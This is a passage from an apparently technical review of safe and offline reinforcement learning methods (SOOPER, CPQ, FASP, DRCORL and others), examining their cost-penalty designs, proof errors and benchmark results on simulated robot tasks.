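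Defenders of caution can also reply that accidents during data collection still matter. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* takes this position and requires the agent to satisfy the safety constraint in every training episode. The paper acknowledges that caution can limit return, because the best policy may lie outside the set that the agent can initially show to be safe. An agent that only looks for reward within that set may never find it, so the agent has to enlarge the set deliberately by collecting data even where it expects little reward.

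The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, does this with a learned model of the environment. The agent practises in the model, where it can fail without harm, and receives a bonus for actions whose predicted outcome is uncertain. In the real environment, the agent still hands over to its fallback policy when the cost might reach the limit. A practice episode ends at the same point, with a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would still earn. The agent thus learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely do better. As the agent collects data, the model's predictions become more certain and the fallback takes over less often.

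CSC has no comparable bonus, so nothing encourages its agent to check whether a veto was mistaken. It also has no fallback policy to make such a check safer. SOOPER, which has both, was used to train a real remote-controlled race car to drive around obstacles, starting from a policy learned in simulation. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled its return and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

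## Does the approach work with recorded data alone?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never acts during training, so it can't fall. But if it underestimates the risk of an action, no fall will correct the estimate until someone deploys the finished policy. Overestimates also persist. If the agent wrongly judges a shortcut to be risky, and that shortcut makes up 1% of the dataset, the agent can't collect more examples to correct the estimate.

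Learning from recorded data alone is called offline reinforcement learning. Limits on failures during training, such as those in CSC's theorems, are irrelevant here. The designer needs the finished policy to be safe, and has to judge its safety from the same data that trained it. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) considered using CSC's reversed penalty, which comes from CQL, a method for fixed datasets. They rejected it in favour of their own design, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ).

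### The case against reversing CQL

They object that a reversed CQL raises the estimated cost of whatever the policy does, including actions that the data cover well. CSC's version also lowers the estimates for recorded actions, but the two effects cancel only where the policy and the data choose an action equally often. To improve on its data, an offline policy has to choose some actions more or less often than the data do.

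Suppose that half the recorded actions in some state are safe and half are unsafe, and that the policy has learned to take only the safe ones. The table formula for CSC's penalty then changes the estimates by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{0.5}-1\right) = +\alpha \ \text{ for safe actions}, \qquad \alpha\left(\frac{0}{0.5}-1\right) = -\alpha \ \text{ for unsafe ones.}$$

The penalty raises the critic's risk estimates for the safe actions and lowers them for the unsafe ones, although the critic has plenty of evidence about both. Xu and colleagues didn't include a reversed CQL among their baselines, so this argument has no measured result to support it.

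They also argue against a simpler design that trains an ordinary cost critic, applies a Lagrangian multiplier, and adds a second constraint to keep the policy close to the data. If half the recorded runs cost 10 and the other half cost 60, a policy that matches the data costs 35 on average and breaks a limit of 30. Deleting the unsafe runs would bring the average below the limit, but those runs often contain the highest rewards. A good offline method should combine safe stretches from both kinds of run.

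### How CPQ works

CPQ raises cost estimates only for actions that look unfamiliar. It first trains a variational autoencoder on the dataset to find them. One network, the encoder, turns an action and its state into a probability distribution over a short numerical code, and a second network rebuilds the action from the code. Training also pulls the codes of recorded actions towards a standard normal distribution, so an unusual action should get a code far from that distribution.

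The program flags an action when the KL divergence between the action's code and the standard normal exceeds a threshold. For a one-dimensional code with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 and a mean of 3 gives 4.5. With a threshold of 1, the program would flag only the action whose code has a mean of 3.

At each training step, the program samples several actions from the policy for every state in the batch and keeps the flagged ones. Writing $\nu$ for the distribution of flagged actions, the cost critic minimises

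$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\nu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]$$

If the detector flags nothing, the loss is the ordinary one. In the earlier example of a short step, a long step and a leap, if the detector flagged only the leap, the penalty would not directly affect the two steps.

The weight $\alpha$ adjusts automatically until the flagged actions' average cost estimate reaches 1.5 times the cost limit. Because only the average has to reach this target, an individual flagged action can still pass as safe. With a limit of 30, the target is 45, and two flagged actions with estimates of 70 and 25 would meet it even though the second is below the limit. Bellman updates also carry some of the overestimate back to the familiar actions that lead to flagged ones.

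CPQ then uses the cost critic to decide which actions may contribute to the reward estimate:

$$Q_R(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_C(s',a')\le d\big)\,Q_R(s',a')\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit $d$ and 0 otherwise, so an action judged unsafe gets a value of zero. The policy update applies the same mask and maximises the resulting value. This works because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, an unsafe action could have the highest value because its value is set to zero.

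### The overestimate failed in a Lagrangian update

Before adopting the mask, Xu and colleagues tried the usual alternative, which is to scale the raised cost estimate by a multiplier and subtract it from the reward. This did not work well in preliminary experiments. They call the critic "distorted" because its high estimates for flagged actions spread to similar, familiar actions.

This distortion affects the mask less because the mask depends only on whether an estimate is above the limit. An estimate of 45 and one of 450 have the same effect. In a Lagrangian update, the larger number would dominate the policy's average cost and drive up the multiplier. But when the critic puts every available action above the limit, the actions all score zero under the mask, and the policy gets no indication of which is least dangerous.

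This finding raises a concern about CSC, which feeds deliberately raised risk estimates into a Lagrangian update. However, Xu and colleagues give no figures for the finding, and CSC's critic receives fresh data that can correct some of the distortion.

### Testing CPQ's theorem

Theorem 1 states how far the penalty raises the estimates once training has converged. For a critic stored as a table,

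$$\hat Q_C = Q_C + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\left[\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ gives the share of each action in the data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, so it adds up the penalties along the path ahead. This part is correct.

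The formula requires some data for every penalised action, since otherwise it divides by zero. That excludes most of the actions CPQ is meant to handle, because motor commands that the detector flags will almost never appear in the dataset. For these actions, the neural network determines how far the estimate rises, as with CSC's penalty, though in CPQ $\alpha$ also stops pushing the estimate up at some point.

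The theorem also says how large $\alpha$ has to be to lift every poorly covered action above the limit. It defines an action as poorly covered if $\pi_\beta/\nu \le \epsilon$ and then requires

$$\alpha \ge 2\epsilon\,\max_{s,a}\Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)(d - Q_C)\Big](s,a)$$

The proof reaches this result through the false claim that $I-\gamma P^\pi$ has only non-negative entries. Its off-diagonal entries are $-\gamma$ times a probability, so they are zero or negative. Its inverse does have only non-negative entries, but multiplying an inequality by $I-\gamma P^\pi$ itself can reverse it.

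The mistake changes the answer. By the Bellman equation, the expression in square brackets equals $(1-\gamma)d - c$, where $c$ is the immediate cost. With a limit of 30 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is at most 0.3, so $\alpha = 0.6\epsilon$ satisfies the theorem's condition. If an action has a true cost of 10 and a coverage ratio of exactly $\epsilon$, and the policy takes only familiar actions afterward, the penalty raises the action's estimated cost by $\alpha/(2\epsilon) = 0.3$, to 10.3. That is well below the limit of 30, so the action is still allowed.

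A simpler condition, $\alpha \ge 2\epsilon \max(d - Q_C)$, is valid because it makes the action's own penalty large enough, whatever happens later on the path. If some actions have a true cost near zero, this requires an $\alpha$ of about $60\epsilon$, a hundred times the printed value. The algorithm is unaffected because it tunes $\alpha$ automatically.

A second theorem bounds the gap in reward between CPQ and the best safe policy that the data support. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is at least 400,000 times the square root of the critics' training error, which is too loose to be of much use for a real network. The theorem's safety guarantee applies to the estimated cost, so it is reassuring only if the critic's estimates are accurate for familiar actions.

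### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost at each step was the torque the robot applied to its joints, as if to protect its motors, and the limit on the discounted total was 30. Each dataset held two million transitions, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward.

The main baselines were Lagrangian versions of two offline methods. BCQ-Lagrangian proposes actions from a model of the data and adjusts them slightly. BEAR-Lagrangian penalises the distance between the policy and the data.

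CPQ earned more reward than BEAR-Lagrangian and BCQ-Lagrangian and kept its cost within the limit. BEAR-Lagrangian has two multipliers, one for cost and one for distance from the data, and they rose in turn until reward had little influence on training. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its results oscillated during training. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the detector mistakenly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar.

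This result was encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Torque gives the critic a graded cost at every step, which is far easier to learn than a rare fall. The safe half of the data also came from a policy trained for the same limit of 30. CPQ differs from the methods it was compared with in its detector, its mask and its lack of a multiplier on cost, so the comparison can't show whether the overestimate produced the gain.

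### CPQ on 38 tasks

Two years later, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They published DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded runs on 38 tasks from three simulators, and trained each method with three cost limits and three random seeds per task.

DSRL reports normalised figures. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 to the highest. The normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. The averages, with reward before cost, were:

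| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Copying safe runs only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

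CPQ did not keep its early advantage over the Lagrangian baselines in both reward and safety. It stayed within the limit more often, on 20 of the 38 tasks against 14 for BEAR-Lagrangian and 8 for BCQ-Lagrangian. But on 14 of those 20 tasks its normalised reward was 0.04 or less, so the agent was safe mainly because it achieved almost nothing. CPQ was both safe and of some use on the other six. BCQ-Lagrangian had a reward of at least 0.23 on all eight of its safe tasks.

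DSRL includes the same three robots as the original paper but adds a speed limit. CPQ met the limit with HalfCheetah and Walker2d, at rewards of 0.29 and 0.04, but not with Hopper. On Walker2d, BCQ-Lagrangian earned a reward of 0.79 at a slightly lower constraint cost than CPQ.

CPQ could also take too much risk. In the two tasks where a car has to press buttons among hazards, its costs were 9.7 and 12.5 times the limit, while BCQ-Lagrangian's were about twice the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to inaccurate cost estimates, which make the safety penalty negligible when they are too low and the agent overly cautious when they are too high. CPQ's penalty guards only against underestimates that come from unfamiliar actions. If the critic has underestimated the cost of a common action, the detector doesn't flag the action and the mask doesn't block it.

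Corrupted data cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the runs so that dangerous ones appeared safe and rewarding. CPQ's reward on SafetyGymnasium tasks dropped sharply and its cost rose.

Copying the safe runs kept average cost within the limit in all three simulators, which none of the three Q-learning methods managed. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded runs given a target reward and cost, had the best overall balance. Several of DSRL's creators also developed that method, so they have a stake in its results, but not in the results for copying safe runs.

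### FASP: lowering reward as well as raising cost

Later methods kept the idea of raising cost estimates but changed what triggers it. FASP, which Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, introduced, also penalises familiar actions that lead to trouble. It gives every recorded action a score based on the costs that followed it:

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

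With costs of 0 or 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, this labels an action unsafe if a cost occurs within 14 steps, counting the current one. The labeling is a simple form of reachability analysis, which determines whether the agent can still avoid danger from its current state. But the label depends on what the recorded policy did next. If a robot leaned and then fell under a poor policy, the lean is labeled unsafe even if a better policy could have recovered.

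FASP trains an autoencoder to generate new state-action pairs and keeps two kinds, those a classifier judges unsafe and those unlike the data. It then trains the cost critic to give these pairs a high average cost and the reward critic to give them a low average reward. Since it generates states as well as actions, the penalty can reach situations missing from the dataset, which CPQ's cannot. (The proof that the cost penalty works repeats CPQ's false claim about $I-\gamma P^\pi$.)

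On nine DSRL tasks, FASP averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08, and stayed within the cost limit on all nine. CPQ averaged a reward of 0.16 and a cost of 2.70, BCQ-Lagrangian 0.76 and 8.35, and BEAR-Lagrangian 0.47 and 5.69. FASP therefore earned slightly less reward than BCQ-Lagrangian at about a hundredth of the cost. Its lead over CPQ does not independently confirm that CPQ is weak, because five of the nine CPQ results match the DSRL figures exactly, and Tao and colleagues probably took them from there.

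FASP updates its policy with a Lagrangian multiplier, the combination that had failed for Xu and colleagues. It may work here because FASP also lowers the reward estimates of the same dangerous pairs, so the multiplier no longer has to outweigh an inflated reward. This is a guess, since no experiment removes either penalty.

Tao and colleagues did vary how far ahead the labels look, with these results for reward and cost:

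| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |

The car lost a third of its reward when the method looked 14 steps ahead instead of 6, but the other two were hardly affected. At 24 steps, those two lost at least half their reward for an unnecessary reduction in cost. The right amount of caution depends on the task, and only a test run showed what it was.

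### DRCORL: using the overestimate as a switch

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DRCORL, which trains its cost critic with a penalty that raises the cost estimates for all the policy's actions, familiar or not. DRCORL also keeps the policy close to a model of the recorded behaviour, so the policy takes most actions about as often as they appear in the data. By CPQ's formula, the penalty then raises the estimates by nearly the same amount for every action, which has the same effect as a stricter cost limit.

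DRCORL trains four cost critics and adds two standard deviations of their estimates to the mean, the same kind of bound that CAL uses online. Offline training collects no new data to bring the critics into agreement, so this margin can persist.

DRCORL uses this bound to choose what each policy update improves. At first, the update only increases reward if the bound is below 80% of the limit, and only reduces cost if it is above 120%. In between, the update combines the reward and cost directions and removes the parts that conflict. This range narrows to zero during training. As with CPQ's mask, a large overestimate affects this choice no more than a small one.

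Guo and colleagues report rewards and costs for four running tasks with a speed limit:

| Task | DRCORL | CPQ | BCQ-Lagrangian | BEAR-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 14.7 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.95 / 104.45 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.26 / 124.05 |
| Walker2d | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

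DRCORL was the only one of the four methods to meet the cost limit on every task. The further tests vary the cost limit and the pull towards the recorded behaviour, so they don't measure how much the four critics contribute. DRCORL has a proven upper bound on how much its policy's cost can exceed that of the data, but the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows an excess of at least 1,400 times the largest cost per step, even though the discounted total can never exceed 100 times that cost.

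CPQ does better on Hopper here than in DSRL, but much worse on HalfCheetah. Its normalised cost on Hopper is 2.11, 15.31 and 0.00 across the three papers. Guo and colleagues used a stricter limit than DSRL, which could explain a higher cost but not a lower one. CPQ's results vary so much between runs that one table isn't enough to rank it.

### Staying with recorded actions instead

A method does not need to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions if its training never evaluates them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, which computes its critics' targets from recorded actions only. Its policy seeks reward in states from which it appears able to avoid every violation, and tries to limit violations in the others. FOCAL still adds some deliberate caution by taking the higher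 of two critics' estimates of danger. Keswani and colleagues report that it met the cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated, with returns that matched or exceeded those of the methods they compared it with.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents QPT, a method that imitates recorded runs and uses reward and cost critics to steer the imitation. In the printed formula, the cost target takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which Xu and colleagues had avoided because it tends to underestimate cost. Hu and colleagues report that QPT still outperformed its rivals across all 38 DSRL tasks. If they ran the formula as printed, a policy that stays close to its data can be safe even when the critics don't overestimate cost.

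CPQ still serves as a baseline, for example in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a strict cost limit of 5. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead compares its method with four newer ones. It also criticizes an earlier evaluation that tested the policy every 20,000 steps and reported the best result. Selecting a policy this way requires a simulator, so the reported score depends on more than recorded data. Using CPQ on a real robot raises the same problem, because its detection threshold needs tuning and a designer who can't run the robot has only the cost critic to tune it by.
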